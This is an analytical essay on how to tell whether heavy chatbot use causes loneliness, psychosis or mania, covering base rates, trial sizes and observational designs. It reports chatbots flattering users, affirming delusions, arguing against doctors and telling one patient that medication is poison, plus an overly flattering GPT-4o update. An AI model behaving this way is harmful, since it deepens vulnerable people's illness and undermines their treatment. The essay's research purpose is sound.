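Suppose mania cuts a woman's sleep from eight hours to four, and she spends the extra time talking to a chatbot she normally uses for half an hour a day. Her use rises to four and a half hours a day in the two weeks before she goes into hospital. Her records would show a steep increase in dose followed by severe illness, even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

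Early psychosis can have a similar effect more slowly. Someone who senses that strangers are sending him signals will want to know what they mean, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in early psychosis often search online about their delusional perceptions. Milder symptoms can precede a first episode by months or longer, so a log that starts three months before hospital treatment may miss the start of the illness.

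Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man whose illness began before his heavy chatbot use. He believed that online media were sending him coded messages, and doctors diagnosed a first psychotic episode. His time online then grew from a few hours of games and social media to most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have prolonged his illness. According to Abesadze and colleagues, it supported his fears about medication, telling him that "all chemicals are poisons", and he stopped taking his tablets. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild contact with other people.

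Evidence that illness increases chatbot use doesn't rule out that chatbot use also worsens illness. However, hours of use just before a crisis are a poor measure of the dose that might have caused it, because illness may already have increased them. Use before any symptoms appeared would be a better measure, but few case reports describe it.

### OpenAI's weekly percentage

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With a billion weekly users, that would be 700,000 people a week. The estimate can't show whether ChatGPT use causes these signs without a comparison rate, such as how often they appear in similar people who don't use it.

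The 0.07% figure is compatible with ChatGPT having no effect. If 0.5% of users have a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder for unrelated reasons, and one in seven of them writes something that reveals it in a given week, that alone gives 0.07%. ChatGPT might be more than doubling the number of users showing these signs if the rate without it were 0.03%. If that rate were 0.10%, ChatGPT might be helping, or its users might already be healthier than average.

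False alarms could also make up much of the figure. Suppose that 0.04% of users are in such an emergency and that OpenAI's system detects half of them, which is 0.02% of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, the total is again 0.07%, and about 70% of the people flagged are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

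The 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues is the share of psychiatric patients with a relevant note in their records over more than three years. OpenAI's numbers are the share of ChatGPT users flagged by software in one week. The researchers write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but agreement between such different measures wouldn't make either more accurate.

### Contribution or coincidence?

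Some cases of psychosis among ChatGPT users could be coincidence, because so many people use it. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, a plausible round figure, then about 250,000 of a billion users will have one even if ChatGPT is harmless, or around 4,800 a week. Many of them will have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand, some for hours, and a few will have chat logs that would look alarming if published.

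Delusions tend to incorporate whatever technology is around. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* cites patients who believed that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts. A man who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission might have believed the same of his television 40 years ago. If so, the chatbot supplied the content of his delusion but didn't cause his illness. Other causes are often present. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) treat the chatbot as one of several factors and not as the main cause.

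Chatbot use may contribute to delusions because a chatbot, unlike a television programme, responds to what the user believes. It can take up a particular delusion, add to it and argue against the user's doctor, and we have logs of chatbots doing this. Friends and relatives can reinforce one another's false beliefs, so it would be surprising if hours of personalised agreement from a chatbot never strengthened a delusion.

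Some cases also lack the usual alternative explanations. A Danish student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, became manic and delusional during about eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed his belief that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, and he is convinced that he wouldn't have become ill without it. But both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill, another relative was dying, and bipolar disorder often begins at his age, so his doctors can't know whether he would have become ill anyway.

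The large number of coincidental cases could hide a causal effect. If ChatGPT raised the risk of a first episode by 10%, there would be 275,000 cases a year instead of 250,000. The extra 25,000 would be a major public health problem, but nobody could tell them apart from the others by reading individual accounts.

I think chatbots have probably worsened some people's existing or emerging delusions, because the logs show a direct way this could happen and the 19-year-old's refusal of medication had obvious consequences. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker. It consists of a handful of cases, and we would expect cases like these by coincidence.

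### How many people would a trial need?

In principle, a trial could settle whether heavy use increases first episodes by assigning some people to it and others to little or no use. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly risks without and with heavy use. The 7.85 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

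If 25 in 100,000 people normally have a first episode each year and heavy use doubles that to 50, then *p*₁ is 0.00025 and *p*₂ is 0.0005. The expression in square brackets is about 0.00075, and the squared difference is 0.0000000625. The study would therefore need about 94,000 people in each group, followed for a year. Researchers would expect only about 24 first episodes in the comparison group and 47 in the heavy-use group.

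| If heavy use raises the risk by | Yearly first episodes per 100,000 heavy users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (triples it) | 75 | 31,000 |
| 100% (doubles it) | 50 | 94,000 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 314,000 |
| 20% | 30 | 1.7 million |

These numbers hold only if everyone follows their instructions and stays in the trial. If heavy use doubled the risk but only half the people assigned to it complied, the group's risk would rise by 50%, and the trial would need 314,000 people per group instead of 94,000.

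At the assumed background rate, we would expect about 0.25 first episodes among the 12,365 people in the 28-day French trial of daily personal conversations. The trial could therefore have had no cases even if AI conversations tripled the risk.

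## Study designs that could establish cause

A trial that could detect a doubling of first psychotic episodes would need about 188,000 people, but a few thousand would be enough for commoner outcomes such as loneliness. Researchers would have to start with a more precise question than whether chatbot use worsens mental health. Hill wrote that for preventive medicine the decisive question is whether changing an exposure would change how often the harm occurs. For chatbots, one such question is:

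*Among adults who have used chatbots for three hours a day for the past six months, does a limit of 30 minutes a day for 12 weeks, compared with no limit, reduce average loneliness at the end of week 12?*

The limit could help these people but not newcomers, or help at 12 weeks but not after a year. Its effect also depends on how people use the two and a half hours they get back. It may help a good deal if they spend the time with friends, but do nothing if they watch videos.

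Researchers must also decide whether to measure the effect of setting a limit or of keeping to it. An *intention-to-treat* analysis, like the main one in Zhao and colleagues' trial, measures the effect of setting a limit, which is what a regulator needs to know.

### Trials of daily limits

The most direct design would recruit people who already use chatbots for three hours a day and randomly assign them to no limit or a daily limit of two hours, one hour or 30 minutes. Random assignment would set the dose, which participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial chose for themselves. Comparing four levels could also show the shape of the dose-response curve, which the 14-day ban tested by Zhao and colleagues could not.

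To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people. For 0.1 SD, that is 1,570. Adjusting for initial loneliness removes some of the scatter in the final scores and multiplies *n* by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between initial and final scores. If *r* is 0.8, each group needs only 36% as many people.

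| True difference | People per group, final scores only | People per group, adjusting for initial scores (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 140 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.033 SD | 14,130 | 5,090 |

A trial with four groups of 565 would need 2,260 people, which is realistic for a well-funded trial. It could detect a threshold at which loneliness jumps by 0.1 SD. If loneliness instead rose by a total of 0.1 SD in three equal steps, the trial could detect the difference between the top and bottom groups but not the individual steps. Detecting each step would require about 5,090 people per group.

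These numbers include only people who finish the trial. *Living with AI Companions* kept 37.1% of its participants for about a year, and at that rate a year-long trial would need to start with about 1,520 people per group to end with 565. The correlation between initial and final scores would probably also be lower after a year. If it fell to 0.6, about 1,000 people in each group would need to finish.

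The biggest practical problem is getting people to keep to a usage limit. Andrea Howard and colleagues asked young adults who used social media for nearly three hours a day to cut down, generally to 30 minutes. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) reports that only 10% of the 346 people with a time limit and follow-up data stayed under 30 minutes for even one week. Wellbeing improved no more among people with a limit than among those without one, but because so few kept to it, we can learn little from this result about the effect of using social media less.

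Usage limits can work better than this. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* describes a trial in which distressed people given a one-hour limit cut their use by half, an average of 78 minutes a day, and became less lonely than the comparison group. The analysis covers only the 219 people who completed the study, and people who couldn't tolerate the limit may have dropped out.

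Software could enforce limits on chatbot use. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an open-source research chatbot that ends the conversation once a participant reaches a usage limit. But participants could open ChatGPT on their phones instead, and heavy users would miss their usual chatbot, which stores their history. A better tool would be a version of Zhao and colleagues' browser extension that blocked every major chatbot after the daily allowance ran out, along with an equivalent for phones.

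A *crossover* trial, in which each person spends some weeks with a limit on chatbot use and some without, would save money, but experience with social media suggests its results would be misleading. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,933 people in which some earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. It reports that they continued to use social media less after the payments ended. If chatbot users did the same after a limit ended, they would also use chatbots less during their weeks without a limit, and the comparison would understate the effect.

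Participants would know which group they were in, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, so researchers should also collect outcomes that expectations are less likely to influence, such as the number of phone calls people make.

### Encouragement and instrumental variables

Instead of imposing a limit, researchers can randomly encourage some people to use chatbots less and then apply the instrumental variable method, as with the voices in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Suppose a nudge cuts average use by 10 minutes a day and average loneliness by 0.05 SD. The estimate is then

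0.05 SD / 10 minutes = 0.005 SD per minute.

That would be 0.3 SD for an hour a day, if the relationship is linear. Estimates like this are usually imprecise. With 2,260 people in each group and adjustment for initial scores, the 95% interval for the fall in loneliness would run from about 0.015 to 0.085 SD, or 0.09 to 0.51 SD for an hour a day.

The calculation is valid only if the nudge affects loneliness solely by changing chatbot use. A message that says "Why not ring a friend instead?" breaks this assumption, because some people will ring a friend without chatting any less. If those calls reduce loneliness by 0.02 SD, reduced chatbot use accounts for only 0.03 SD of the fall, and the correct estimate is 0.18 SD per hour rather than 0.3.

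The error is much larger when the message barely reduces use. If the message cut use by only 2 minutes, dividing the same 0.02 SD by 2 minutes would give an estimated effect of 0.6 SD per hour, even if the chatbot were harmless.

A short delay before the chatbot opens would be a better nudge than advice, since it doesn't mention friends or loneliness. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025) tested an app that made 269 teenagers get past obstacles, such as a wait, before using social media, and their activity fell by 31% to 36%. Paying people to cut down is riskier, because the money itself might improve their mood. Someone who gave up an hour a day for three weeks at $2.50 an hour would earn $52.50. Researchers could address this by paying the comparison group a similar amount for something unrelated.

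The estimate also applies only to people who use the chatbot less because of the nudge. An average cut of 10 minutes might mean that one person in six cut their use by an hour and nobody else changed. They may have wanted to cut down already, while the most attached users may have ignored the message, so we would learn little about the group we are most worried about. The method also assumes that the nudge doesn't make anyone use the chatbot more.

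The French trial of daily personal conversations used an encouragement design, but encouraged more use rather than less. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) set out their analysis in advance. They planned to measure how many days people talked to an AI about personal matters, but their main estimate is the effect of being *asked* to do so.

That was a sensible choice because participants counted their own days. Suppose the encouraged group reported 15 more days of conversation than the comparison group and ended up 0.06 SD lonelier, or 0.004 SD per day. If the reports were exaggerated and the true difference was 10 days, the correct figure would be 0.006 SD per day, but the 0.06 SD difference between the groups would still be correct.

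### Outages, retired models and age limits

Companies sometimes change the dose for reasons unrelated to any one user's mood. Researchers can treat such a change as a *natural experiment* by comparing people before and after it, or people it affected with people it didn't.

The largest study of this kind so far, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), covers companion chatbots. It listed 30 shutdowns, bans, restrictions and model changes on 19 platforms, and analysed 19 of these events through Reddit. The researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments made in communities devoted to the chatbots between 90 days before and 14 days after each event. They used software to identify which ones expressed loneliness, anxiety or other kinds of distress. They then tested whether distress jumped on the day of the event, allowing for earlier trends and for what was happening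 in three unrelated communities.

The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% (95% interval 0.3% to 20.6%), and the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5% (1.2% lower to 25.3% higher). Loneliness did not clearly rise on average, but it rose more when the change removed something users relied on for the relationship, and when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

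These results don't mean that the chatbots had been good for people, because losing a companion is itself a shock, and some users describe it as a death. Two weeks of Reddit posts are also little evidence of whether someone will be better off in six months. The same shock would distort any study that uses a shutdown to estimate the effect of ordinary use.

The increase may also partly reflect who was posting. Suppose a community has 1,000 posts a day, 50 of which express anxiety. A shutdown brings in 100 extra posts, including 10 anxious ones from people who were already anxious but usually don't post. The odds of an anxious post rise by about 10%, although nobody has become more anxious. Do and colleagues also included events in which users kept some access only if there was a documented negative reaction, which makes a rise in distress more likely.

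Outages are less like a bereavement because users expect the service to return. But most last only hours, so they could affect how lonely people feel that day, though probably not how lonely they are in general. Researchers would also need to be surveying people daily before the outage began.

Age restrictions could let researchers study a longer loss of access. In late 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then removed their access to open-ended chat. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. If average loneliness scores fell from 50 to 48 among the 17-year-olds and rose from 46 to 47 among the 18-year-olds, the estimated effect of the restrictions would be a fall of 3 points. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without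 the restrictions. That assumption might be wrong, because many 18-year-olds are leaving school and moving away from home. Some 17-year-olds will also have lied about their age or switched to another chatbot.

*Parallel trends* before a change support this assumption but can't prove it. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied the method to Reddit users who took up AI companions and found no sign that their trends had diverged from those of comparison users beforehand. According to Do and colleagues, distress then increased in several respects among the companion users. But these people chose when to start, and a sudden event such as a breakup could have caused both the distress and the decision to download a companion app without affecting the earlier trend.

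A change in how a chatbot responds may be more informative than its removal. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Users still had their chatbot, so researchers with access to the logs could test whether signs of delusional thinking became more common during those days and fell afterwards. But a few days may be too short for a delusion to develop, and the results would be hard to interpret if the flattering model only led people who were already ill to express more delusional thoughts.

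Companies could easily make all these studies much stronger. If everyone under 18 is going to lose access within two months, a company can pick at random who loses it first. Those who still have access would be a proper comparison group during those two months, and nobody would lose access they would otherwise have kept.

### Emulating a trial with existing records

*Target trial emulation* means writing the rules of an ideal randomised trial and applying them as closely as possible to existing data. *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) describes it as increasingly common where real trials are impractical. A study of companion chatbots could link a company's usage logs to health records.

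| Rule | Ideal trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | New users with no psychiatric treatment in the past two years | The same, according to the health records |
| Dose in the first 30 days | Over an hour a day or under 15 minutes a day | The same, according to the logs |
| Who gets which dose | Chance decides | Users decide, and researchers adjust for age, income and medical history |
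| When counting starts | Day 31 | Day 31 |
| Outcome | First antidepressant prescription in the next year | The same, according to the health records |

The date from which a study starts counting outcomes can bias its result. Suppose a researcher defines heavy users as people who kept up an hour a day for six months, and counts hospital admissions from the day they signed up. Anyone admitted in month three stops chatting and never qualifies as a heavy user. If 1% of all users enter hospital each month whatever their use, about 11% of light users will be admitted within a year, but only about 6% of heavy users, because no one admitted in the first six months can be in that group. Heavy use would appear to roughly halve the risk. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*, and starting the count on day 31 for everyone avoids it.

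Depression may affect how much people use chatbots, just as it can change what they eat. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* emulated a trial of diets among Australians aged 70 and over, then repeated the analysis without people who had depressive symptoms or took antidepressants at the start. A chatbot study should also emulate a trial and repeat the analysis with these exclusions.

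A study could also use the design of *Risk of major adverse cardiovascular events with aripiprazole*, which compared people starting one antipsychotic with people starting others, rather than with people taking none. It could compare new users of a companion chatbot with new users of an absorbing online game, whom they probably resemble more than they resemble people who downloaded nothing that month. The result would be the effect of the chatbot relative to the game.

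Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the word "emulation" is too strong, because existing data can't reproduce random assignment. A woman who has just lost her job, for example, may sign up for a chatbot and use it for two hours a day, but her health records won't show the job loss until she sees a doctor. Adjusting for medical history also misses most loneliness, because people rarely report it to a doctor.

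Researchers could test the method by emulating a completed trial. If they used logs and surveys of people who happened to stop using ChatGPT for two weeks and found a result similar to that of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, we would have more reason to trust emulations of longer periods.

### Comparing a person's heavy weeks with their other weeks

For acute episodes such as mania, researchers can use a *self-controlled case series*. They include only people who had an episode, and test whether it was more likely to happen in that person's weeks of heavy chatbot use than in their other weeks. Genes, childhood and long-standing illness can't distort the comparison, because they don't change from week to week. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Self‐Controlled Designs in Pharmacoepidemiology*, explain that the method suits short-lived exposures and sudden outcomes with a known date.

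Suppose 200 people with bipolar disorder each had one manic episode last year, and each had 8 weeks of heavy chatbot use and 44 other weeks. If 60 of the episodes began in heavy weeks, the rates are

heavy weeks: 60 / (200 × 8) = 0.0375 per week

other weeks: 140 / (200 × 44) = 0.0159 per week.

Episodes were therefore about 2.4 times as frequent in heavy weeks. The study needed only 200 people, far fewer than a trial of first psychotic episodes would need.

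The weakness is that early mania makes people talk more, including to chatbots. If it caused the heavy use in 30 of those 60 weeks, counting those 30 as ordinary weeks would make the rates almost equal, and the true ratio would be about 1.

The method works better for vaccines, since people seldom get vaccinated because they are becoming manic. *Short-term risk of psychiatric adverse events following COVID-19 vaccination* used it for outcomes that included psychoses.

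One remedy is to ignore use just before the episode. *Association between venlafaxine use and the risk of withdrawal from nonopioid substances* left a seven-day gap for a similar reason, and compared its patients with people who had the same event two to six months later. A week might cover much of the build-up to some manic episodes, but it would be far too short for a first episode of psychosis, in which milder symptoms can begin months earlier. Longer gaps, however, discard the weeks in which a chatbot would be most likely to do harm.

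Other changes within the year can also distort the results. A student may sleep badly and chat all night during exams, and the lost sleep could trigger the mania. Someone who chats for four hours every day of the year has no lighter weeks, so this method can't show what constant heavy use does. An episode may also change later use, for instance if relatives take away the patient's phone. Bots and colleagues describe versions of the method for such cases. These versions are essential for studying suicide, because death ends the observation period.

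### Ethics and access to data

Researchers can test for cause without assigning people with a history of psychosis to spend six hours a day with a flattering chatbot, which would be unethical. One trial could limit people's use, so that nobody uses a chatbot more than they already choose to. Another could compare the ordinary product with a safer version that questions delusional ideas or ends conversations at midnight.

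Both still carry risks. A sudden limit might distress people who depend on a companion, so researchers should reduce the dose gradually, give plenty of warning and exclude people in crisis. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss. In a trial of safer designs, staff must step in when they see a participant becoming ill, whichever group the person is in. Stepping in may prevent the outcome the trial was meant to count, so the trial will need more people.

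Most of the data needed for the observational designs belong to the companies. OpenAI could run classifiers over more than 3 million conversations for its study with MIT, but outside researchers have to ask users for their data or use what is public. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, notes that researchers' software can't request data from the platform, so the study used only chatbots that anyone can view without an account. Companies already run their own experiments. Chai, a companion app, tested limits on how much chat history users could see, according to Do and colleagues, but such tests don't help outsiders unless the company measures wellbeing and publishes the results.

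Hopkins and colleagues describe the safety work of AI developers as uneven and only partly transparent. They want governments to require monitoring after release, with public reports of harm, as governments do for medicines. For most of the designs here, researchers wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations. A company could send each consenting user's daily minutes of use and model version to an independent body, which would link them to dates of diagnosis and hospital admission and remove the names. Research on flattery or delusions would need some information about the content of conversations, but software could reduce that content to a few scores before any data left the company.

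Requiring consent also biases the sample, because people who are ashamed of their chatbot use or suspicious of researchers will refuse more often. People developing paranoid delusions about AI are especially unlikely to agree.

### Hill's other viewpoints

No single study design can establish whether heavier chatbot use worsens mental health, so it helps to consider the studies together. Besides the dose-response gradient, Hill listed eight viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* points out that he also warned that systematic error is often larger than random error.

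| Viewpoint | Loneliness | Delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is the association large? | Missed. Most differences are around 0.1 SD. | Unclear. Frequent users had 2.6 times the odds of elevated psychosis risk, with no adjustment. |
| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Partly met. The French and American trials point the same way, but smaller trials found no change. | Partly met. Cases from several countries look alike, but few studies have a comparison group. |
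| Specificity: does the exposure go with one particular outcome? | Missed. Loneliness has many causes. | Missed. So do delusions. |
| Temporality: does the exposure come first? | Met in the randomised trials. Panel studies point both ways. | Mostly missed. Symptoms often begin before the heavy use. |
| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Met. Chatbots can replace contact with people. | Met. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe how an agreeable chatbot could reinforce a vulnerable user's beliefs. |
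| Coherence: does it fit what else we know? | Partly met. Lonely people also seek out chatbots, which explains some of the pattern. | Partly met. Delusions have always absorbed new technology. |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Partly met, for short periods. | Missed. |
| Analogy: do similar exposures have similar effects? | Partly met. Breaks from social media have small and disputed benefits. | Met. Friends and relatives can reinforce a person's false beliefs. |

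Researchers can use specificity to test the adjustment in an emulated trial. Chatbot use can't plausibly cause appendicitis, so if the trial found that heavy users had more appendicitis as well as more depression, the adjustment must have missed some difference between heavy and light users, and the depression result would also be suspect.
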